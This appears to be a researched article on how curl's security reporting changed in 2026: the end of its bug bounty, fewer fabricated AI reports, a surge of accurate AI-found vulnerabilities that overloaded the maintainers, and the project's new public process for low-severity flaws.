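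The reward was zero throughout these months, yet reports rose from a few to about seventy a week and fell back to eight. One low month in February is therefore weak evidence that the money mattered. The cause of the swings is unclear. When several days passed without a report in April, Stenberg mentioned in his letter of 24 April a joke going round that the AI companies had raised their prices. Prices may have played some part, since someone who pays for a long run of an AI model has costs again, unlike the person who pasted a chatbot's answer into a form in 2025.

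By mid-November 2026, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as the 87 that the bounty produced in nearly seven years. In April he had expected curl to publish about 50 in the whole year. The 81 include any confirmed in January, before the bounty closed, and five from a scan that the team had requested, but excluding these would hardly change the comparison.

curl's code had not suddenly become worse. In May, Stenberg found that a vulnerability had typically been in the code for about seven years by the time curl made it public, and that this figure was fairly stable. One that curl published in March had been there for almost 25. The new finds also tend to be less serious than the old ones, according to Stenberg's slides for his talk on 6 October, so 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 were probably worth less to curl's users than 81 from the bounty years.

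### Fewer inventions, but still many dead ends

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* on 22 October that slop had been "practically gone" since the spring. AI had still played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months, but the reports were now typically accurate, though much too long.

Part of the change could come from how reports are labelled, because a polished but wrong report is harder to recognise as slop than one about a function that doesn't exist. But the share of reports that described ordinary bugs also rose, and that share doesn't depend on which reports are called slop. It was 19% up to late 2024, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, put it at about 43% for most of 2026.

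Counting both vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs, nearly 60% of the reports in 2026 identified something wrong with curl, compared with 35% up to late 2024. The 2026 figure is rough because it combines the rate of confirmed vulnerabilities from April with the average share of ordinary bugs over a longer period, but reports had clearly become more accurate.

The remaining 40% or so either needed no code fix or reported nothing new. Some concerned unclear documentation. Others may have been duplicates, which had become common because several people were running the same tools on the same code. At April's rate, 40% is three or four reports a week, about as many as curl received in total in a typical week of 2025.

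So the team probably had no fewer dead-end reports to look into, even though far fewer of them were fabricated. By that measure, it is hard to call ending the payments a success.

By late 2026, the team had started to be stricter about what it counted as a vulnerability. It now dismisses as ordinary bugs some far-fetched flaws that it would once have rated LOW. A lower confirmed rate in the autumn therefore may not mean that reports had got worse.

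In November, Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, sent curl a single batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from its OSS Scanner, which looks for vulnerabilities in important open-source projects. Max Dymond, a curl developer, had signed curl up for the scanner. The curl team accepted five (11%) as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining report proposed a fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

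At a rate of 15%, the team would have confirmed about seven of the 45 claims, so five is not unusually low. Forty-one of the claims described real problems, but only five were vulnerabilities, even though no one could earn a reward by exaggerating. The tools themselves seem prone to calling ordinary bugs vulnerabilities. However, Anthropic rated 44 of the flaws LOW and one MEDIUM, so Stenberg may well have been right to blame the top reward for the number of reports labelled critical.

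### The money, the move or the tools?

Stenberg's counts can't fully separate the effects of the missing reward, the move to GitHub and better AI tools, but we would expect each to affect the reports differently.

| What happened | If the missing reward was the cause | If the move to GitHub was the cause | If better AI tools were the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few reports in February | Expected | Expected | Not expected |
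| New reports at once on returning to HackerOne | Not expected | Expected | Neither way |
| Slop stayed low on HackerOne | Expected | Not expected | Expected |
| Many more real vulnerabilities | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |
| Same shift at other projects | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |

The move to GitHub plausibly explains the dip in February, but it doesn't explain well why slop stayed low afterwards. From 1 March, anyone could again send reports through the same platform as before. If slop had fallen only because people didn't know where to send reports, it should have returned when the other reports did.

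Removing the reward would plausibly drive away people who were guessing for money, but it can't create good reports. In 2025, curl received three or four reports a week, and about 5% of them identified vulnerabilities. For that share to reach 15% through the loss of bad reports alone, the total would have had to fall by two thirds, to little more than one a week. Instead the total rose to 8.4 a week, and the number that identified vulnerabilities rose about sevenfold, from roughly one every six weeks to more than one a week. Something other than the missing reward must have produced the additional good reports.

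When someone asked why the quality of reports had changed so abruptly around the time curl was away from HackerOne, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Curl had in fact just stopped paying for reports, so he presumably meant that the team had done nothing else to improve them. He also had to judge the tools from the reports, because reporters rarely tell him which model they used.

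The curl team's own use of an AI code analyser gives more direct evidence about the tools. In the week of 20 March, the team turned the analyser up to its highest setting and got a list of almost 100 issues, of which Stenberg guessed that 80–90% were accurate. No outside reporter was involved and no reward was offered, so neither the reward nor the platform can have affected the result. A week earlier, he had believed the main AI analysers had already reported most of what they could find in curl.

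Good tools already existed before the spring, however. Joshua Rogers had used one to find real mistakes in curl in the autumn of 2025, when slop was near its worst, and AI analysers were the main reason curl fixed about 400 bugs in each of the two releases before March. If tools explain the change, it is probably because ordinary reporters gained access in the spring to tools as good as those a few specialists already had. That fits the timing, but it is an inference.

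Better tools can also get rid of slop without changing people's motives, because they can do the checking that bounty hunters had little incentive to do. By October 2026, reports to curl often came with a good reproducer. Stenberg wrote that making one used to be a very complicated part of the reporter's work and was now "just a prompt or two". An AI tool that runs its own reproducer can drop a false claim before anyone sends it, even if its user is as careless as before.

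The same improvement would explain why people send more reports without payment. If someone values an hour at 20 dollars, a ten-minute report with a 15% chance of success is worth sending when success is worth at least 22 dollars to them. At a 0.5% chance, it would have to be worth 667 dollars. For many people, having their name on a curl vulnerability is surely worth 22 dollars without any cash. If the report takes a full hour, the figure rises to 133 dollars, which is still a modest value for public credit in such well-known software.

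The missing reward may still have kept slop away. After January, a person with a bad tool and no interest in curl had less reason to send a report, and by 13 March no reporter had even mentioned the lack of a reward. If many people had still been hoping for cash, somebody would probably have asked about it. But some slop arrived in February without a reward, so money can't have been the only motive.

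Checking what happened to the people who sent slop in 2025 could help answer this, and anybody could try it because curl publishes its closed HackerOne reports. If those people disappeared after January, the money probably explains much of the change. If they came back with accurate reports, better tools probably do. But the team banned people for sending slop, so anyone who returned after a ban would have needed a new name and would be hard to trace.

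### What happened at other projects

Stenberg asked on Mastodon in April whether other open-source projects were seeing more reports of better quality. More than twenty said yes, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python, Django, Ruby, Wireshark and git. He called the poll unscientific. His followers chose whether to answer, those who had noticed the trend were more likely to do so, and they gave impressions instead of counts. Even so, curl's decision to stop paying is unlikely to explain why reports improved at so many other projects in the same few months.

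Some of these projects had a bounty and others did not. Mozilla has long paid for flaws in Firefox. Ruby was one of the paying projects whose report numbers had stayed flat in HackerOne's January comparison, but by April it was reporting the same rise as curl. Reports had also surged at the project Stenberg heard about at FOSDEM, which had never paid. Because reports rose at projects with and without rewards, the rise is hard to attribute to any project's payment policy.

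Software companies were also fixing an unusually large number of flaws. In his October slides, Stenberg listed 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox that spring, 127 in Chrome, up from 30, and at least 52 at Apple, up from 20. Companies may have found many of these themselves, so the figures are weak evidence about bounties, but they support the view that finding real flaws had become much easier.

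The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions in the spring. It had run since 2012 and awarded more than $1.5 million, 80% of it for finding flaws and 20% for helping to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. In a statement that did not blame slop, HackerOne argued that AI was helping researchers find flaws faster and in more places, and that this had upset the balance between finding flaws and having the capacity to fix them.

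Stenberg's reason in January was nearly the opposite. He stopped the payments because too few reports were real, while the fund stopped because people were finding more real flaws than open-source developers could handle. Stenberg still saw the two decisions as related, and said curl had been "just slightly ahead".

The pause would also have affected what curl could learn by keeping its bounty. If Stenberg had kept it in January, the fund would have stopped taking new claims for curl about two months later, just as accurate reports were becoming common. curl would then have had to find other money or end the payments anyway.

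Node.js ended up in that position. It had taken part in the fund since 2016 and paused its own bounty when the money stopped. The Node.js team pointed out in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that it had not made the decision to stop the money.

Google took another approach and stopped accepting AI reports in March, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). That account is second-hand and very short, and how many reports this excludes depends largely on what counts as an AI report. Refusing every report that involved AI would have left curl with none by the autumn.

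To settle whether ending the payments reduced slop at curl, we would need monthly slop counts from a bounty that kept paying through the spring of 2026 and did not change its rules. If slop vanished there too, changes in the AI tools explain the drop. If it persisted there but not at curl, Stenberg's decision to stop paying deserves much of the credit. His poll did not collect such counts, and the pause at the Internet Bug Bounty removed several of the most suitable projects from the comparison.

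Bounties that continued don't isolate the effect of ending payments either, because many of them became stricter, for instance through HackerOne's new identity checks. The new rules, the better tools or both could have caused any fall in slop at these programs. Whether slop also fell where rewards continued is therefore still an open question.

Node.js might come closest to answering whether ending payments reduces reports, because it tightened its rules on who could report before it lost its rewards. The rules changed in January and February, while rewards were still available. Monthly counts of invented reports could show how many still arrived under the stricter rules, and whether the number fell further after the rewards ended.

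## Who reports to curl without pay, and what does that cost the team?

Most people who report vulnerabilities to curl are strangers to the team, and many use only a hacker alias, so nobody knows why most of them do it. The best-known reporters whom curl didn't pay in 2026 were employed by security firms or AI companies, which often used their finds as publicity. Curl published more vulnerabilities in 2026 than in any earlier year, largely because of accurate reports like theirs. These reports also exhausted the team, because a real flaw needs a fix and an advisory, which take more work than answering a false report.

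### Accurate AI reports came before the bounty ended

On 11 August 2025, while curl was still paying, Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) called this the first report whose senders seemed to have used AI to spot a vulnerability accurately. A month later, Joshua Rogers reported a flaw in curl's code for logging in to file servers with Kerberos, a system for proving a user's identity. The flaw was real, but no attacker could reach it because another bug kept the code from working at all. curl's developers removed the feature.

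Rogers nearly didn't report the bugs he found. He told Elektroniktidningen, for its article *AI slop?*, that he could see the bugs in the code but still worried about the tiny chance that he was wrong and would end up in curl's "hall of shame". He had worked in security for fifteen years, so public ridicule can evidently worry skilled reporters as well as careless ones.

Stenberg asked Rogers how he had found the flaws, then asked for the full list, which Rogers had not yet checked, and offered to triage it himself. The list contained more than two hundred possible issues, most of them from an AI code analyser called ZeroPath, and about 50 led to fixes. Rogers then sent two more lists, with 47 and 158 issues. Stanislav Fort of the security firm AISLE sent about twenty. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of 17 October 2025, the team had by then gone through 809 issues and fixed about 15%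 of them, or roughly 120.

Most of these were small mistakes, but some showed that the tools could compare curl's code with the rules of a protocol. In TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol, a program should accept data only from the server that answered first. curl didn't check this, so someone else on the network could have inserted their own data into a download. The tools could also examine code for operating systems that the team rarely tests, because they read the source code without building the program.

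The team made no fix for about 85% of the issues, but Stenberg was still delighted with the lists. He wrote that few entries were obviously false, and that many of the others were too minor to bother with or open to argument. It probably also helped that Rogers offered the issues as things to look at, instead of sending hundreds of separate reports and insisting that curl was in danger.

Over roughly the same months, the team added fifteen reports to its public collection of AI slop. Rogers also used AI, but had a specialised tool and knew enough to check its results.

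### What the companies found in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model Mythos from the public, saying the model was dangerously good at finding security flaws. It offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed a contract but never got access, so someone else ran the scan and sent him the results on 6 May.

Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it LOW (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Mythos also described about twenty flaws that it did not call vulnerabilities, and nearly all were real.

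Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". But other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and he acknowledged that most of the easy finds were therefore gone.

At the start of June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably using OpenAI's models, and produced a list of 22 issues, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 12 June 2026. One was a vulnerability, and the others were ordinary bugs, unclear documentation and a few false alarms. The week was probably part of Patch the Planet, a programme that Trail of Bits and OpenAI announced later that month. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the programme aims to reduce the burden on maintainers, with security engineers reviewing the findings first. In its first week, the engineers proposed 64 code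 changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

On 24 August, Stenberg posted that only three vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, and that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything else. AISLE then ran its own system on curl, and a day later Stenberg posted a new score, "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". Six of the 29 reports became CVEs, all rated LOW. According to AISLE, one was a false positive and the rest were minor bugs. Fort (2026) called the result "six to zero" in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*.

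That score didn't show which company had the better tool. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported a much more serious flaw that was not among AISLE's 29. The flaw was almost certainly in the code AISLE had scanned, because curl had made no release since 2 September and doesn't normally give CVEs to flaws in unreleased code.

Stenberg confirms AISLE's figure of 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year. He says this is more than any other group or person has found in curl, and that he has had "nothing but positive experiences" of working with the firm. By AISLE's count, five of the 35 came before the bounty ended and 18 came from an audit it did for the October release at Stenberg's request. AISLE therefore found 30 of the 52 vulnerabilities that curl published from June to October.

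One company reported more than half of the curl vulnerabilities published in those months. If it lost interest, fewer might be published, though other people would probably find many of the same flaws. Stenberg thinks this is true of the flaws Anthropic's scans find, because many people now have capable tools.

### The flaw rated HIGH

On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the HTTP/2 upload flaw, CVE-2026-92392. She had found it with the company's OSS Scanner. An attack works roughly like this, according to Stenberg:

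1. A program starts uploading data to the attacker's server. The server makes it pause, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer, but keeps the connection open.
2. libcurl ends the transfer but wrongly keeps a pointer to its "handle", the block of memory that describes the transfer. The program then frees that memory.
3. As libcurl shuts down, it sets aside memory for incoming data and may get the same block. It also sends the server a request that reveals where things are in the program's memory.
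4. The server fills the block with its own data. libcurl still treats the block as the old handle, looks there for the address of a function to run, and runs the attacker's code instead.

The attack works only if the upload is about 135 kilobytes and the attacker knows the victim's type of processor. The program must also set aside memory in a particular order, which varies between systems. Failed attacks would most likely just crash the program, so the team rated the flaw HIGH rather than CRITICAL.

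Stenberg (2026) noted in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the flaw Tong reported was only the third HIGH flaw curl had published since 2021. The team confirmed it within hours. Tong had supplied a reproducer in a ready-made software package that let anyone run the attack, and Stenberg recommended her report to his readers. A HIGH flaw typically earned almost 5,000 dollars under the bounty in late 2024, but Anthropic got no reward for this one.

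The find persuaded Stenberg that regular scans would be useful, and curl joined OSS Scanner at the end of October. The team accepted only five of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities in the first batch, all rated LOW severity, and classed most of the rest as ordinary bugs. The batch also included 23 flaws that Anthropic itself called ordinary bugs, which the team had not analysed by 18 November. Stenberg called the severity of the findings "trivial" and wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if this continued.

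The table leaves out flaws that Mythos and OSS Scanner themselves classed as ordinary bugs.

| Scan in 2026 | Issues listed | Accepted as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |
| Total | 101 | 13 |

The total is 13%, slightly below the bounty's 15% in its better years. But most of the other 88 issues were real bugs, whereas about two thirds of the bounty's reports up to late 2024 described neither a vulnerability nor a bug.

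### Why do it for nothing?

People at Anthropic, AISLE and Trail of Bits are unpaid only in the sense that curl doesn't pay them. Their employers do.

Credit is the best-documented motive. Rogers said fame was the real reward for a vulnerability in curl, and curl's advisories name the reporter and often the employer. curl's *CVE-2026-9080* (2026) credits Rogers, listed with "Aisle Research", for the report and part of the fix. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) names Stephan Zeisberg and his firm, Security Research Labs. Rogers was working for a cryptocurrency company in October 2025, so his finds in curl may have helped him get work with AISLE, but this is a guess.

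A dispute over a certificate bug suggests how much a CVE can matter to a reporter. curl could wrongly accept a website's security certificate if the site's name began with a dot. The internet's normal address system doesn't allow such names, so an attacker would need other access to exploit the bug. The team fixed it in December 2025 but refused to give it a CVE. In February 2026 the reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that oversees curl's CVE decisions. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and agreed with the team in June. Stenberg wondered why the CVE was so important but declined to speculate. The reporter had submitted the bug while the bounty was still open, so money may have been part of the original motive.

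Security firms use what they find in curl to attract customers. Fort's account of the six CVEs ends with an offer of a code audit, AISLE presents curl as a "customer story", and ZeroPath quotes Stenberg's surprise at its tool's results in its publicity. The firms probably searched curl for this purpose, though that is an inference.

curl is also a good place to test an AI tool. Fort argued that it was better than an ordinary benchmark because nobody knew the answers beforehand and the maintainers, not AISLE, decided which finds were real. Others may have taken the Mythos result as a challenge. Stenberg published it on 11 May, and on 14 May curl received 18 reports within 24 hours. SecurityWeek described the vulnerabilities fixed in June as the result of a "community effort" after the Mythos scan. Reports were already arriving quickly before Stenberg's post, though, so the timing is only suggestive.

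There is less evidence that people report flaws because they use curl and want it to work. OpenAI says it wants to help maintainers, which may well be true, but it also benefits from showing what its models can do. Stenberg noticed that AI tools usually find bugs no user has ever run into, so few of the people reporting them can have started with a problem of their own. Some may still be checking curl because their products depend on it.

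These motives come mainly from reporters who are well known or work for companies. Stenberg says most reports come from people who have never reported anything to curl before. Their reasons may be different.

In January, Stenberg predicted that the best reporters would stay without the money. Rogers did, though by May he was reporting under AISLE's name.

### An accurate report is more work

The team can close a false report once it has disproved the claim, but it has to take a real vulnerability through every later step, from agreeing on its severity to publishing the advisory. Stenberg wrote in his 26 May blog post, *The pressure*, that he was spending almost all his days on this work.

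Stenberg has not published an average time for a real vulnerability, so the difference is hard to put in hours. But the 18 reports that arrived on 14 May, a Swedish public holiday, equalled two months' worth from two years earlier, according to his weekly letter of 18 May 2026. At two person-hours each, the rough figure for a slop report, triage alone would take the team 36 person-hours. The team had assessed most of them by the following Monday, and Stenberg was worried about falling behind because another such day could come at any time.

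Reports have also become tiring to read. Stenberg complained in October that they now run to hundreds of lines and often explain the same thing several times. He wants reporters to write the first paragraph themselves and explain the problem in a few sentences. If they can't, he thinks they don't understand it well enough to report it.

Duplicate reports add to the team's work, and so does publishing fixes. Stenberg wrote that as soon as curl announces new CVEs, "an army of AI-using researchers" feeds them to AI models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. This can expose a bad fix, but it can also bring in another batch of reports.

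The hardest question is often whether a real bug is a vulnerability. libcurl has hundreds of options, and AI models try combinations that no real program is likely to use. When something unexpected happens, the reporter calls it a vulnerability. Sometimes the fault would appear every time a program used that combination, so the programmer would notice it long before an attacker could benefit.

People overrate their finds too, and even the team can be unsure whether a bug is a vulnerability. In his letter of 18 April, Stenberg wrote that the day before he had confirmed what would have been the seventh vulnerability waiting for the next release, then decided it was "just a bug".

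If the team dismisses a real vulnerability, users may not know that they need to update. If it gives a harmless bug a CVE, security teams around the world have to check their systems and perhaps install a new version for no benefit. With perhaps thirty billion copies of curl in use, Stenberg thinks this adds up to a lot of wasted work, even though most of it is done by people outside the curl team.

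### The record year

Stenberg kept raising his forecast of curl's CVEs for 2026. In April he expected about 50, by 5 June about 60, and a week later more than 70. curl reached that number in October.

| Release | CVEs published |
|---|---|
| January to May 2026 | 18 |
| 24 June | 18 |
| 2 September | 10 |
| 14 October | 24 |
| Total | 70 |

According to Stenberg, curl had more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined. In his weekly letter of 14 November 2026, he wrote that another eighteen were waiting for the December release, which would bring the total published in 2026 to 88. That is more than the 81 confirmed in 2026 by then, probably because curl published some flaws early in the year that it had confirmed in 2025.

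For Stenberg, the pressure was mainly mental. The team could have left the reports unread, but its members felt responsible for software they had helped put into so many devices. A list of unchecked possible vulnerabilities weighed on him. In *The pressure*, he wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time, and that he might soon have to reduce them. He worried about his teammates too.

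Security reports took time from the team's other work. In early June 2026, Stenberg apologised to curl's developers because the reports had kept him from reviewing their proposed changes, he wrote in his weekly letter of 5 June. When the team stopped taking reports in July, its members quickly felt relieved and returned to code they had neglected. By October all the key maintainers were overloaded again, and in mid-November Stenberg still struggled to find time to develop curl.

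Stenberg wanted companies that use curl to buy support contracts so that the project could pay more developers to share the work. He expected little to change, writing in *The pressure* that "there are no life boats for us."

Other projects also seem to be receiving reports of flaws faster than they can fix them. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. The true share is probably higher, since some projects may have fixed flaws without telling the company. Others may have only just received their reports.

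### What curl gets for the work

Some of the flaws were very old, including one from March 2001 that curl fixed in June. libcurl could reuse an open connection after a program had changed the certificate it used to identify itself to the server, so a request could go out under the old identity. SecurityWeek reported that this could let someone bypass a login check.

The reproducers that now come with many reports remain useful after triage because the team can turn them into permanent tests that catch the same mistake if it returns. Some reporters also suggest fixes. In the OSS Scanner batch, a few suggested fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a developer had to work through the long report and write the fix. By 18 November, the team had still not dealt with eleven of the bugs.

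Stenberg complained in January that reporters liked to find flaws in curl but rarely helped to improve it. AISLE's staff have since written several dozen changes to curl's code. Stenberg (2026) also counted 85 contributors to the September release, 55 of them new. Twenty-nine people contributed code for the first time. He did not say how many of them first got involved through a security report.

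Nearly all the flaws found in 2026 were LOW or MEDIUM, and many would probably never have harmed anyone. Still, the upload flaw is a strong reason to keep reading the reports. Anthropic's scanner found that flaw and later produced the 45 claims that Stenberg considered trivial, so nobody can tell whether a report is trivial without reading it.

Many people who object to AI on ethical grounds tell Stenberg to ignore every report made with it. He answered in October that this would leave real flaws in place and be close to a "betrayal" of curl's users. Attackers can use the same tools, so an ignored vulnerability remains dangerous.

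Stenberg pointed out that no law requires an open-source project to fix its flaws, but curl would lose its good reputation if it stopped fixing them. Some of its developers also sell support, and their contracts require them to provide secure versions. He thinks they wouldn't have those customers without curl's record on security.

The team has considered dismissing every vulnerability rated LOW, which would remove most of the work. But a reporter can appeal if curl refuses to issue a CVE. Stenberg explained that if the flaw is a real vulnerability, someone else will issue the CVE, and the team will have to deal with it anyway.

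## How does curl receive security reports now?

curl still pays nothing for security reports, and anyone can now read most of them as soon as they arrive. Since 26 October 2026, the team has asked people to report LOW and MEDIUM flaws in curl's public issue tracker on GitHub. Only HIGH and CRITICAL flaws go privately to HackerOne. This nearly reverses the old rule. Under curl's earlier policy, nobody was supposed to enter a vulnerability in the public tracker, or discuss it on a public mailing list, before the official announcement.

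### The rules in force

| | LOW or MEDIUM | HIGH or CRITICAL |
|---|---|---|
| Where to report it | GitHub issue tracker | HackerOne |
| Who can read the report | Anyone | The reporter and the security team |
| Where developers work on the fix | In public | In a private branch, a separate copy of the code |
| When the fix enters the public code | As soon as it works | At most 48 hours before the release |
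| Reward | None | None |

Someone who isn't sure how serious a flaw is can start on HackerOne. If the team thinks the flaw is LOW or MEDIUM, it asks the reporter to resubmit it on GitHub, then closes and publishes the original report. The discussion can then continue in public, though the team hasn't yet accepted the flaw as a vulnerability. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) estimated that over the last few years the team could quickly place more than 90% of all reports below HIGH.

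The team doesn't accept reports by email because it loses track of them and can't easily publish them afterwards. It also asks people to explain the problem briefly in their "own human voice" instead of pasting in long AI-written explanations. Reporters may still use AI to find a flaw, and curl's policy asks them only to spend a few extra minutes making the report easy to read.

In a guide to good reports, Stenberg asked for more than the policy requires: a reproducer, a proposed fix and the earliest version of curl that has the flaw. If the reporter doesn't supply a reproducer, the team has to write one, because it needs a test for the fix. He also asked anyone who has found several flaws to check whether the team wants them separately or in one list.

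Some of the policy's limits apply to the unusual cases that AI tools tend to find. The team is unlikely to rate a flaw above LOW if basic testing would probably reveal it. It sets a higher bar for flaws that only an attacker already on the user's machine or local network could exploit. It closes a LOW or MEDIUM report without action if the flaw exists only in releases more than three years old, which the developers call "lost causes".

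### What happens to a LOW report

One of the 45 findings that Anthropic's OSS Scanner produced in November is a good example. Anthropic rated it MEDIUM, but the curl team decided it was LOW. Under the new rules, such a report goes through these steps:

1. The reporter opens an issue on GitHub. In this case Anthropic had emailed all 45 findings together, so Stenberg filed each one himself, spread over several days to go easier on the team.
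2. A maintainer adds the tag "vuln:ASSESS", which shows that the team has yet to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. Anyone can comment.
3. The team replaces that tag with "vuln:LOW", "vuln:MEDIUM" or "vuln:NONE". The last means that the report describes an ordinary bug, or that the risk is too small to count. Anyone who disagrees can argue for a different rating.
4. Developers work on the fix in an ordinary pull request. They merge it as soon as it works and close the issue.
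5. If the flaw is a vulnerability, the team reserves a CVE number and drafts the advisory in the public repository for curl's website. Anyone can suggest corrections.
6. On the day of the release that contains the fix, the team publishes the advisory and sends the details to the CVE database.

The first step depends on somebody noticing that an issue is about security. The first people to use the new system mostly didn't mention security in their issue titles. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) hoped that others would speak up if the team missed a security issue.

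He also distinguished "public" flaws from "published" ones. A flaw is public once somebody describes it on GitHub, but the team doesn't publish it to the CVE database until release day, which may be several weeks later. Most companies learn about flaws from tools that read that database, so an attacker who watches curl's GitHub pages can know about a flaw weeks before the typical user's security team does.

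### What happens to a HIGH report

The HTTP/2 upload flaw, for example, went through the private route. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported it on 15 September, before the October change, but the team still handles flaws rated HIGH in much the same way.

The team brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October, which cut the wait for the fix from 43 days to 29. It could have released sooner, but Stenberg wrote that the team didn't want to cause new problems by rushing. The extra time also let the developers fix many less serious flaws in the same release.

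A week beforehand, Stenberg announced the flaw's CVE number, its severity and the release date, but not how it worked. He promised to share the flaw and its fix before the public release with the mailing list for makers of open-source operating systems and with companies that pay for curl support. The mailing list doesn't accept undisclosed flaws more than seven days before publication, so its members have at most a week to prepare.

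On release day the team published everything, including Tong's report and reproducer. Stenberg also released updates to three older curl versions for users who don't want to move to the latest one. According to his letter of 16 October, these updates needed 55 separate patches to cover all the known vulnerabilities.

The policy also has a procedure for emergencies the normal process can't handle, such as when attackers already have working code or someone has leaked the secret. Any member of the security team can declare a "major incident". The team then names one person to lead the technical work and another to deal with the public.

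### Why curl left GitHub in February

The curl team has changed its reporting channel three times in 2026. It moved all reports to GitHub when the bounty ended, returned to HackerOne on 1 March, and sent the less serious reports to GitHub in October. It used a different part of GitHub each time.

In February it used GitHub's private vulnerability reporting, a feature that many open-source projects rely on. Stenberg had assumed it would be good enough for curl too, since the team had no particular special requirements. By 1 March he had a list of fifteen faults, which he passed on to GitHub. Some were small annoyances, such as a missing button for quoting another person's comment, but a few affected how the team works:

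- GitHub emailed the full text of each report to the people it notified, and the team could not turn this off. Email isn't reliably secure, so a secret flaw could leak before anyone had fixed it.
- The team could not publish a report it had rejected, as it normally does.
- Reports had no labels, so the team could not mark the ones that were slop and count them later.
- Members of the team had no way to comment among themselves, out of the reporter's sight, when they needed to discuss abuse or sensitive details.
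- The team could not enter its own CVE numbers, even though curl issues them itself.

Stenberg wrote that he now wondered how other open-source projects could use GitHub's private reporting feature. The alternatives were not much better, since few of GitHub's competitors offer private reporting and the team would struggle to track open cases by email. So curl returned to HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, but without offering rewards.

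Most of these faults don't matter for the public tracker that curl has used since October. Its issues have labels, and its reports are already public, so an email can't leak them and the team doesn't need to publish rejected ones separately. The team writes its advisories in its own repository, so it doesn't depend on GitHub's form for the CVE number. The lack of private comments is still a disadvantage, though presumably a smaller one when the flaws are less serious.

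### The summer of bliss

The return to HackerOne gave the team a better way to manage reports but did not reduce their number, and by June the maintainers wanted a rest. They closed the HackerOne form from 1 July until 3 August and called the break the "summer of bliss". They also delayed the next release by two weeks, to 2 September, to leave time for any backlog.

The break applied only to security reports. Developers could still discuss ordinary bugs and propose changes on GitHub, and companies with paid support contracts got full service. Stenberg wrote that the team would read about any emergencies in August, or earlier if someone bought a support contract.

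Before the break, someone reminded the curl team that, as a CNA, it must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg replied that curl would ignore them anyway, and that the organisation above it in the CVE system could issue a CVE number in an emergency. According to daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026), nobody needed an emergency number. Stenberg thought that one person had sent a report to his private email address, and he ignored it.

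No company bought support in response to the break, so Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. He may be right, but many of them may not have known about the break, or even that their products contain curl. He also thought it unlikely that attackers had gained an advantage, but said it was too early to know.

The first report arrived within thirty minutes of the form reopening. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week*, August 8, 2026, that the team had received seven reports by the end of the week, one of which described a LOW vulnerability. The team had feared an avalanche. In late May, curl had been getting more than one report a day. At that rate, at least 33 would have arrived during the break, so most of the people who would have sent them did not send them as soon as the form reopened.

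It is unclear what happened to those reports. Some people may have lost interest. Others may have turned to other projects, since the other security teams Stenberg belongs to saw no real slowdown in July, or waited until the autumn, when curl's numbers rose again. If some of the missing reports described real flaws, the break delayed the fixes, but no records exist to work out how many.

Several other open-source projects took a similar break. Stenberg called curl's break possibly the team's best decision in a long while and expected to repeat it. But a break only gives the team rest, and by mid-October the team was getting about ten reports a day.

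### The case for working in public

Stenberg wrote that those October reports convinced him that something had to change, and the security team agreed on the new policy after discussing it. He called the policy part of a "survival strategy" and warned that more steps might follow.

He accepted that a public report takes as much work as a private one, but he hopes more people will share the work. Under the old system, only the reporter and a team of about six could discuss a report before the release. Now anyone can test the claim, write the fix, or find out which version introduced the flaw.

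More people can also check the fix before it reaches users. Researchers with AI tools already examine curl's security fixes after each release, and Stenberg would rather they did so while the team can still correct the fix. Operating system makers can follow the work and prepare their own updates earlier.

GitHub also saves a smaller amount of work on most reports. If a report on HackerOne turned out to describe an ordinary bug, somebody had to move it to the public tracker. On GitHub it is already in the right place, and the team only has to change a tag, which Stenberg called "really convenient". The team could do this for 36 of the 45 November findings.

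Josh Bressers, who writes the blog *Open Source Security*, wants other projects to copy the policy. Bressers (2026) argued in *Dear Open Source Developers* that keeping flaws secret made sense when people reported a few hundred a year, but that a few hundred new CVEs now appear each day. Developers handling a secret flaw have to remember who knows what and can't use their public code, automatic tests or usual reviewers. In his experience, most leaks happen because someone forgets one of the many steps, and he thinks it is unreasonable to expect volunteers to do this work.

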